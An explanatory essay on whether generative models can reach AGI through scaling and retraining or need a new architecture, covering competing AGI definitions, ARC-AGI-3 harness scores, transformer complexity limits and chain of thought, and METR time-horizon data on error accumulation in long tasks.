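# Does AGI need a new architecture, or is improving generative models enough?

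## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, but the term refers to AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Such a system could work across many subjects and learn new ones, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. The leading AI systems of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are generative models. They produce data such as text or images, usually by predicting the next piece from the pieces before it. Developers have made them far more capable within a few years, largely by enlarging them and training them for longer. Researchers disagree about whether more of this improvement will lead to AGI. Doubters say the models seem to lack some human abilities, such as lasting memory, learning on the job or from few examples, and a sense of how physical situations unfold. Many of them attribute this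 to the models' structure, or architecture, and conclude that only a new one will provide the missing abilities.

Some of the doubters helped build the field. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, describes several who have left large AI companies to try something else. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not expect scaling language models alone to produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that an "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research must now take over again. But the article also says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

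### How a current system works

A large language model (LLM) handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To a text x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the model assigns the probability

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

which is the product, over every position t, of the probability of the token there given all the tokens before it. For "the cat sat" the model multiplies p(the), p(cat | the) and p(sat | the cat). To write, it computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

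The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over sequences, so it rules out very little by itself. If generative models have a built-in limit, it must come from the network that computes each factor, the training that shaped the network, or the decision to predict tokens at all. Much of the dispute is about which of these is the source.

The network is nearly always a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention lets each position draw on the positions before it. Every position produces three vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. For a position with query q, the network scores each position j up to and including its own as sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. It converts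 the scores into shares that add up to one, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sᵢ), and passes on the mixture Σ aⱼvⱼ. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the position of "it" can take most of its mixture from "cat". After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Attention covers only the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that text's length.

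Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers start from random weights (the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections) and run the network over a very large body of text. At each token they compute −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability, and they adjust the weights in small steps to lower the average. The exponential of that average is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ in an essay from around 30 November 2026, and proposed it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for safety thresholds, according to a summary in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Someone who thinks that predicting tokens is the wrong task would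 not accept that measure.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. This teaches the model to write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before an answer. It also rewards the model for producing text that succeeds at a task, whereas earlier training rewarded it only for matching what people had written. The network still emits one token at a time, so the phrase "just predicting the next token" describes the mechanics correctly, as the magazine Transformer notes. But models have had to build complex representations of language to predict as well as they do.

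Developers then freeze the weights and release the model. Whatever a user tells the model enters its context window, and the model can often improve at a task from that material alone. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model retains none of the text once it leaves the window. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, partly compensates by storing notes, supplying tools such as a web browser, and selecting what enters the context window. When a history grows too long, the scaffold can replace it with a summary so that work can continue, a process called compaction.

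### Four grades of change

Developers can alter a system of this kind at four depths.

| Grade | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold change | Tools, stored notes, compaction, the choice of what enters the context window | The weights |
| Retraining | The weights, through more data, more computing power or new reinforcement-learning tasks | The structure of the network |
| Redesign | The structure, for instance through a memory module that the network rewrites as it reads, or recurrence, where the network carries a state forward from step to step | Generative prediction |
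| Replacement | Generative prediction itself | In most proposals, neural networks of some kind |

LeCun proposes replacing generative models with a system that would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the individual words or pixels.

People use "breakthrough" for a retraining, a redesign or a replacement, often without making clear which they mean. A new training method can be a breakthrough even if the transformer stays the same, so Sutskever's call for a return to research does not, on its own, commit him to a new architecture. The claim that AGI needs an architectural breakthrough is narrower. It holds that some capability cannot be achieved at any feasible scale unless the architecture changes, so a redesign that only achieves the capability with fewer resources does not count. This claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because one clear success through a scaffold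 change or retraining refutes it for that capability, while a failure at today's scale leaves open whether a larger model would succeed.

Some disagreements about test scores disappear once it is clear what was measured. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), require exploration, planning, memory and the discovery of goals. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's own harness tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered, as the news site The Decoder reported, that identical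 settings for every company keep the comparison fair. Both are right, because ARC Prize was comparing models under common conditions, while OpenAI was measuring how much a different harness improved one model's score.

The confusion returned in September with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning state between requests and uses compaction. News coverage compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected that coverage, including TNW's own, by explaining that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came with a new model, and the score alone cannot show whether retraining or a redesign produced it. The further rise to 99.9% came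 from a change to the scaffold.

### What counts as AGI

Whether a scaffold's contribution should count depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use.

The most common definitions of AGI in industry and policy are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, and Sarma and colleagues use similar wording. A 2025 report on Europe's preparedness by RAND and the think tank Centre for Future Generations restricts the definition to cognitive work, so a system can qualify without a body. These definitions leave open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Such details matter, since two wordings of the target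 produced median dates 69 years apart in one survey of AI researchers. Under these definitions, it doesn't matter how a system does the work, so a fixed model inside a good scaffold can qualify as easily as one that learned the job by itself.

ARC Prize rejects this approach. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. This follows François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark in 2019 and defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the tasks. On this view, skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like. To learn to drive, a writer in Transformer needed about 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, while the model behind Waymo's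 robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. A robotaxi that carries paying passengers does economically valuable work, but it learns far less efficiently than a human. As a practical test, ARC Prize (2025) proposes that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

A third approach tests human cognitive abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory on which most modern intelligence tests draw, and gives each ability 10 of the 100 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning about new problems, 4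 for working memory and, like GPT-4, none for storing new long-term memories. Those totals are now old, but a system that is perfect at everything else and cannot store new long-term memories would still score only 90 and not be AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with a precise standard of comparison and a century of test construction behind it, but points out that the equal weighting and the adaptation of the tests to machines are choices made for AI, not dictated by the underlying theory. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to avoid tasks that a system could solve by compensating for an ability it lacks, and notes kept by a scaffold could well count as such compensation.

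Because these definitions differ so much, the same system can count as AGI under one and not under another. In September 2026, OpenAI presented Astra as AGI that had arrived or was about to. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates it to the first large language models. He considers generality separate from level of ability, so those models could be general while barely articulate, just as a pocket calculator can be superhuman while narrow. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole Internet. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence of human-level efficiency in those games, but still declined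 to call it AGI. Under a test by exhaustion, beating one benchmark is not enough to show that a system is AGI.

### Reaching AGI and capturing its value

Arguments for incremental improvement tend to conflate the claim that it will lead to AGI with the weaker claim that it will yield most of AGI's value, whether or not the result counts as AGI.

The claims are nearly the same if AGI means doing most economically valuable work, but they differ under the other definitions. A model that stores no long-term memories fails the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, yet it might do a great deal of paid work if a scaffold gives it the right notes each day. Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that their score does not directly predict automation. The weaker claim has a separate problem if most of AGI's value lies in discovery. ARC Prize grants that AI can automate many valuable tasks but maintains that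 only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. If that is true, a system could take over most of today's tasks and still miss most of what AGI would be worth.

A system's value also depends on how widely it is used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. Electrification took two to four decades to show up in the productivity of American manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Slow adoption would limit the value of a true AGI too, at least at first, so it isn't an argument for a new architecture. A fair comparison is between an improved generative model and AGI at the same stage of deployment.

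### Where forecasters part

What Sarma and colleagues call the capability crux is the question of whether existing deep-learning architectures will reach AGI with more computing power and data. They divide it into whether the gains from scale will continue and whether those gains lead to general intelligence at all. Their account sorts the main positions as follows:

- Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of current architectures, with incremental improvements and help from AI in the research itself, to become AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
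- The nearer group of "paradigm shift advocates" expects scaling to go on paying but thinks that targeted architectural innovations are also necessary, which puts AGI in the mid-2030s or the 2040s.
- The more sceptical group thinks that deep learning will run into fundamental limits and that AGI must wait for a new paradigm, perhaps until the 2050s or later.
- Economic sceptics may accept any of these dates for the technology and doubt that economic transformation will follow quickly.

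RAND's division is useful, but the line between the two camps is unclear. It assigns "incremental" changes to the architecture to the maximalists and "targeted" ones to their opponents, so a memory module added to a transformer could support either camp. In terms of the four grades, both camps accept scaffold changes and retraining, but they disagree about redesign. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text under human direction and checking, and it still places LeCun at Meta.) *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a preprint by a lawyer in New Delhi, fits neither camp. It argues that general intelligence has 23 separate preconditions, some of them legal and economic, and that neither scaling alone nor any single architectural advance can meet them all.

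Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides predict that benchmark scores will keep rising, but they disagree about whether the gains will carry over to unfamiliar tasks, reasoning about cause and effect, and long, multi-step problems.

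## What a transformer can compute, and what written reasoning adds

One argument for a new architecture rests on theorems about transformers that answer immediately, whereas today's leading models write a chain of thought first. A transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), however hard the question is. Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as the input gets longer, so a transformer that answers immediately should fail on them once the input is long enough. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because the limit holds for any choice of weights.

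### Fixed depth and the class TC⁰

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) wired without loops from the input bits to an output bit. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

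TC⁰ contains the problems that such families can solve with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n). Its gates may also take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ restricts each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with log n. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside P. Most theorists believe that the three differ, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody has proved even that TC⁰ differs from P.

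Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have at most on the order of log n bits, which is about enough to store a position in an input of length n. Proofs of this kind work by replacing every part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. The majority gates are needed for attention, which averages up to n numbers. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so the circuit's total depth doesn't either.

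The precision condition matters because some earlier proofs that transformers are as powerful as any computer assumed infinitely precise numbers. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits however long the input is, which is less precision than the theorem allows. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical, so coarse rounding does not cause the limit.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations, however large the network is. Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training at huge scale practical, and they conjecture that any architecture equally suited to parallel processing will have similar limits. If they are right, a new architecture that escapes the bound may also lose the parallelism that made scaling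 possible. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that the same bound applies to common state-space models, even though these carry a running summary from token to token and so look better suited to sequential work.

Merrill and Sabharwal state two limits on their result. It is asymptotic, so a transformer may still solve these problems when the input is small. It also does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does.

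### Following a ball under five cups

A shell game shows both the limit and the way around it. Five identical cups stand in a row with a ball under the second, and someone repeatedly swaps two neighbouring cups. If the swaps are positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, the ball moves to position 3, stays there, moves to 4 and ends at 5. If the same four swaps happen in reverse order, it ends at position 1. The ball's final position therefore depends on the order of the swaps, not just on how many there are of each kind.

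Liu and Lee (2026) proved in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that deciding whether a series of swaps has returned every cup to its starting place is NC¹-complete for five or more cups. This means the task is in NC¹ and every other problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. If a transformer could solve it in a single pass at every length, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, which few theorists expect. The task is easy with two cups because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and three or four cups may also allow shortcuts.

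Researchers study cup shuffling because many other tasks share its structure. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses rearranging five or more objects as a model for state tracking in general, meaning any task in which a series of events keeps changing a situation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that following a chess game from a list of starting and target squares is just as hard, by encoding the rearrangements as chess moves.

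However, the limit applies only when the number of swaps is unbounded, and the number of layers needed to track the cups grows slowly as swaps are added. Instead of processing the swaps one by one, a network can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. A transformer with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle follow a million swaps in a single pass, and each additional round would double the number it could follow.

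If the model writes the ball's position after each swap (3, 3, 4, 5), it needs only the previous entry and the next swap to produce each new entry. A few layers can look up the result, and the work per entry stays the same however long the series is. The written text serves as a memory that the model updates after each swap.

*Statler* (2023), a study of robot planning, showed this difference in an early experiment. It gave GPT-3 a text version of the three-cup game and tried three prompts. The first asked only for the final state, the second asked for all the intermediate states, and the third had the model write the new state immediately after reading each swap. The third prompt did best, and its lead grew with the number of swaps.

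Tests of this kind need a careful baseline. After only a few swaps between neighbouring cups, the ball is probably still near its start, so a model can guess its position better than chance without tracking the swaps. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) trains variants of a state-space model on the five-cup game and counts a model as tracking the ball only if it beats the best guess based on the starting position and the number of swaps.

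Newer models still fail when the cups game is shown on video. Liu and Lee generated videos of three identical cups or cards and five swaps, and every existing model they tried scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini-3-Pro at 34%. Gemini had scored 80% on the cups-game clips in an established video benchmark, but that fell to 31% once Liu and Lee removed clips that could be solved without tracking, such as those with a transparent cup. The circuit bound doesn't explain this failure, because it applies only to five or more cups and because Gemini wrote out the swaps before answering. Gemini failed because it misperceived the video and listed swaps that had not happened, so its written reasoning led to a wrong answer. When Liu and Lee trained another model, Molmo2, to write the path of each object as it moved, its accuracy rose above 90% with no change to its architecture.

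### How power grows with the number of written steps

Written steps help in general because they let a transformer perform more operations in sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that the network's depth limits the number of serial computations when the model answers at once, but writing T intermediate steps allows about T of them.

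Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made the relation exact. Let t be the number of tokens that the model writes before answering an input of length n, and let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve in this way. Let TIME(t) be the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, solves in about t steps. Then, apart from logarithmic factors on the right,

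TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that a transformer can carry out one step of any computation by writing one token. The right side means that a chain of t tokens can't replace a computation that needs far more than t² + n² steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey describes transformers with logarithmic precision as follows.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that a transformer can solve |
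|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as the cups, but none that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape through a head that moves one place at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step, with the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so to find the symbol now under the head, it uses attention to add up all the earlier movements to get the current position, find the last time the head was there, and retrieve the symbol written then.

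Some of these constructions use an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the chosen positions and ignores the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also change how the network normalises its vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that the result in the last row of the table also holds for ordinary attention. The amount of computation required is a more serious concern. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps will often be infeasible in practice, since even n² steps is a lot for a long document.

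Chain of thought doesn't change a transformer's architecture. Developers obtain it through prompts and retraining, so the depth limit isn't a barrier that only an architectural breakthrough can remove. A critic can reply that this is a clumsy way to reason, because each step must pass through a single token. Looped transformers are a redesign that avoids this by sending the network's internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that they can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can in the same number of rounds, and that they can do strictly more when both are limited to about log n rounds. This makes looped transformers more efficient, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers are unable to do the same work with longer chains.

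### Universal computation

A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A language model with a limited context window and nothing else isn't universal, because it can distinguish only finitely many inputs. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) showed that adding an external memory is enough to make such a model universal. His software fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model, searched the output for simple assignments such as a new value for a variable, stored them, and fetched the next prompt. The prompts described a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. To prove that the system worked, Schuurmans had to check only 29 cases, and Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B answered all of them correctly with its weights unchanged.

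This success did not extend to some other models, and Schuurmans could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory. Their model uses a long string as a queue. It reads a short window at the front, adds its output to the end, and moves the window forward by one symbol. In normal generation, by contrast, new text directly follows the text the model has just read. The researchers reduced a universal machine to 2,027 rules of the form "when you see these two symbols, write this". With all the rules in its prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every one correctly.

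The result rules out the argument that some computations are beyond a language model of this kind in principle, but it offers little support for the view that such a model will become AGI. The researchers designed the program themselves, and the model only had to follow it. The method is also extremely slow, since moving the simulated head one place right in a string of 1,000 symbols takes nearly a billion iterations. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that even a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from just the three before it, can be universal under the same procedure. Nobody expects general intelligence from a 4-gram model, so proving that a model is universal does not settle whether AGI needs a new architecture.

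### Whether training finds the right program

All these results show that suitable weights or prompts exist. Schuurmans and colleagues note that proofs about what an architecture can express usually don't address whether a network could learn the necessary weights from data. If the training examples are short, a method that works only on short inputs can score as well as a general one, so training doesn't push the network toward the general method. For example, the game with two cups is in TC⁰, but Liu and Lee cite several studies in which networks handled longer series reliably only after training on the intermediate steps.

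Sceptics often cite *Faith and Fate* (2023) as evidence of the same gap. In it, Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, which all require combining many small steps. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time and did far worse on longer ones. The researchers then trained GPT-3 specifically on these tasks. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations seen in training and had not learned a general procedure. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the finding that GPT-4's performance fell as the chain of dependent steps grew longer, which we would expect if a transformer's limited depth restricts what it can compute.

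But multiplication is in TC⁰, so the circuit bound can't explain why the models failed at it. Later work confirmed that training was the obstacle. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model released in 2019, on multiplication with the working written out, then gradually removed the written steps. The model ended up multiplying nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any working. Current products can also avoid the problem by running code.

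A larger controversy followed in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium sizes, but at larger sizes the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

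Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the model Claude Opus. He objected that long solutions didn't fit within the output limit, so a model using the right method could still score zero. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models produced correct ones.

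The objection about river crossing is decisive, but the one about output length explains only part of the Hanoi result. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks need over 300,000 tokens, far beyond the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, yet accuracy had already collapsed at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles to address these criticisms. Reasoning models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable cases. They still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in shorter stages.

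The Apple result therefore still shows that the models failed to carry out a known procedure reliably over hundreds of moves. Small errors accumulating over the steps could produce that failure. The depth limit does not explain it, because the models were writing out their moves and each move depends on a simple rule. The models tested are also several generations old, so the problem sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

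### The claim that no neural network is enough

Some critics go further and reject neural networks at any scale. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that these networks are static function approximators, which map inputs to outputs in a fixed way, and that they lack the internal structure genuine understanding requires. Bui draws partly on two older arguments. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese writes fluent-looking replies by following a rulebook, which suggests that following rules is not the same as understanding. The Gödelian argument is that minds are not machines, because mathematicians can recognise truths that a given formal system cannot prove.

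Neither argument helps the case for a new architecture, because if they succeed, they count against every computer program, including whatever replaces the transformer. Bui doesn't fully rely on them either, proposing an answer to the first and arguing against the second in the paper's appendices. Both arguments are also about understanding, whereas common definitions of AGI are about what a system can do or how efficiently it learns.

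The objection that neural networks are static is accurate for a single pass, but a model that reads its own output carries out a process in which each step depends on the last, and the universality results show that such a process can implement any algorithm. Bui is right that theorems about what a network can approximate don't settle whether it will become intelligent, because they don't show that training will find the right weights. The lack of such a proof doesn't make it impossible, though. The strongest part of the objection is that current networks can't restructure themselves, since their weights stay frozen during use however much they write.

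## Errors over long tasks

Chain of thought lets a model take as many steps as a problem needs, but each step is also a chance to go wrong. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that this dooms any model that writes one token after another. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and no later token can repair the damage. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

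P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would solve the problem.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal. Suppose a system still makes an error once in 100 steps but detects and corrects nine errors in ten. Its rate of lasting errors is 0.001 per step, so it succeeds 90% of the time over 100 steps and 37% of the time over 1,000, but still fails almost every time over 10,000. If e is the rate of lasting errors, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, so cutting e tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on task length. LeCun's conclusion also requires that developers can't keep lowering e in a model that generates tokens.

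The formula would also apply to a person, or to the system LeCun proposes, if their mistakes were independent and permanent. Many of a reasoning model's mistakes aren't permanent, because the model can reread what it has written and go back to an earlier point, and a scaffold can test its work. But the Tower of Hanoi failures described earlier are consistent with accumulating mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also suggests that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

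### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how models' success declines as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR's staff estimate how long human experts need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run each model several times on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined in the same way. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

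Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, the agent has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

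The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than the model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
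| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. The result for Opus 4.5 is much harder to reconcile with a constant rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview. That would raise the ratio to at most 0.25, still below the prediction.

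### Failures that cluster

One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its failure rate would be constant within each task, but its overall 80% horizon would be about 7 minutes and its 50% horizon about 44 minutes, an 80%-to-50% ratio of 0.16. Failures on the hard tasks would bring its overall success rate below 80% early, but successes on the easy tasks would keep it near 50% for much longer.

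Repeated runs suggest that models fail in this way. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length had the same chance of success, we'd expect mixed results on nearly all of them. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that across METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, we'd expect about 60%.

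Another explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he replaced his formula with the Weibull distribution,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

where λ sets the overall scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. The AI models had values around 0.6, which implies a ratio of about 0.15 between the two horizons. Newer models improved through λ, with little change in k. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord, because a lower k would have explained its unusually wide gap, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models.

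Zhao shows that we can't distinguish these explanations from the curves alone. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of METR's type could result from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Ord had raised part of this problem in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao therefore looks at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at comparable two-hour tasks. For the leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate implies that two successes at one hour are about as likely as one success at 1 hour 26 minutes. Because that is less than two hours, it suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded.

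However, that evidence is fragile. When Zhao uses only the tasks in the newer data whose lengths come from timing people, none of the ten leading models shows a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the rise is real, it could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. (The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.)

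The clustering of errors weakens LeCun's argument but doesn't refute it. If errors were random, a model would fail some runs of a task and complete others. A model that fails every run probably lacks something the task requires, and more retries won't help much. Retraining might supply what is missing, or the model might need a redesign, and we can't determine which from success rates.

People's success rate may also fall more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. In METR's original data, humans succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but the humans still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would point to an inefficiency in the current AI paradigm. He also warned that combining results from people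 of different ability could produce the same pattern. His later essay gives the humans a k of 0.37, but a mix of abilities could explain that number too.

### How fast horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Under the half-life model, each doubling means the failure rate per minute of human work has halved.

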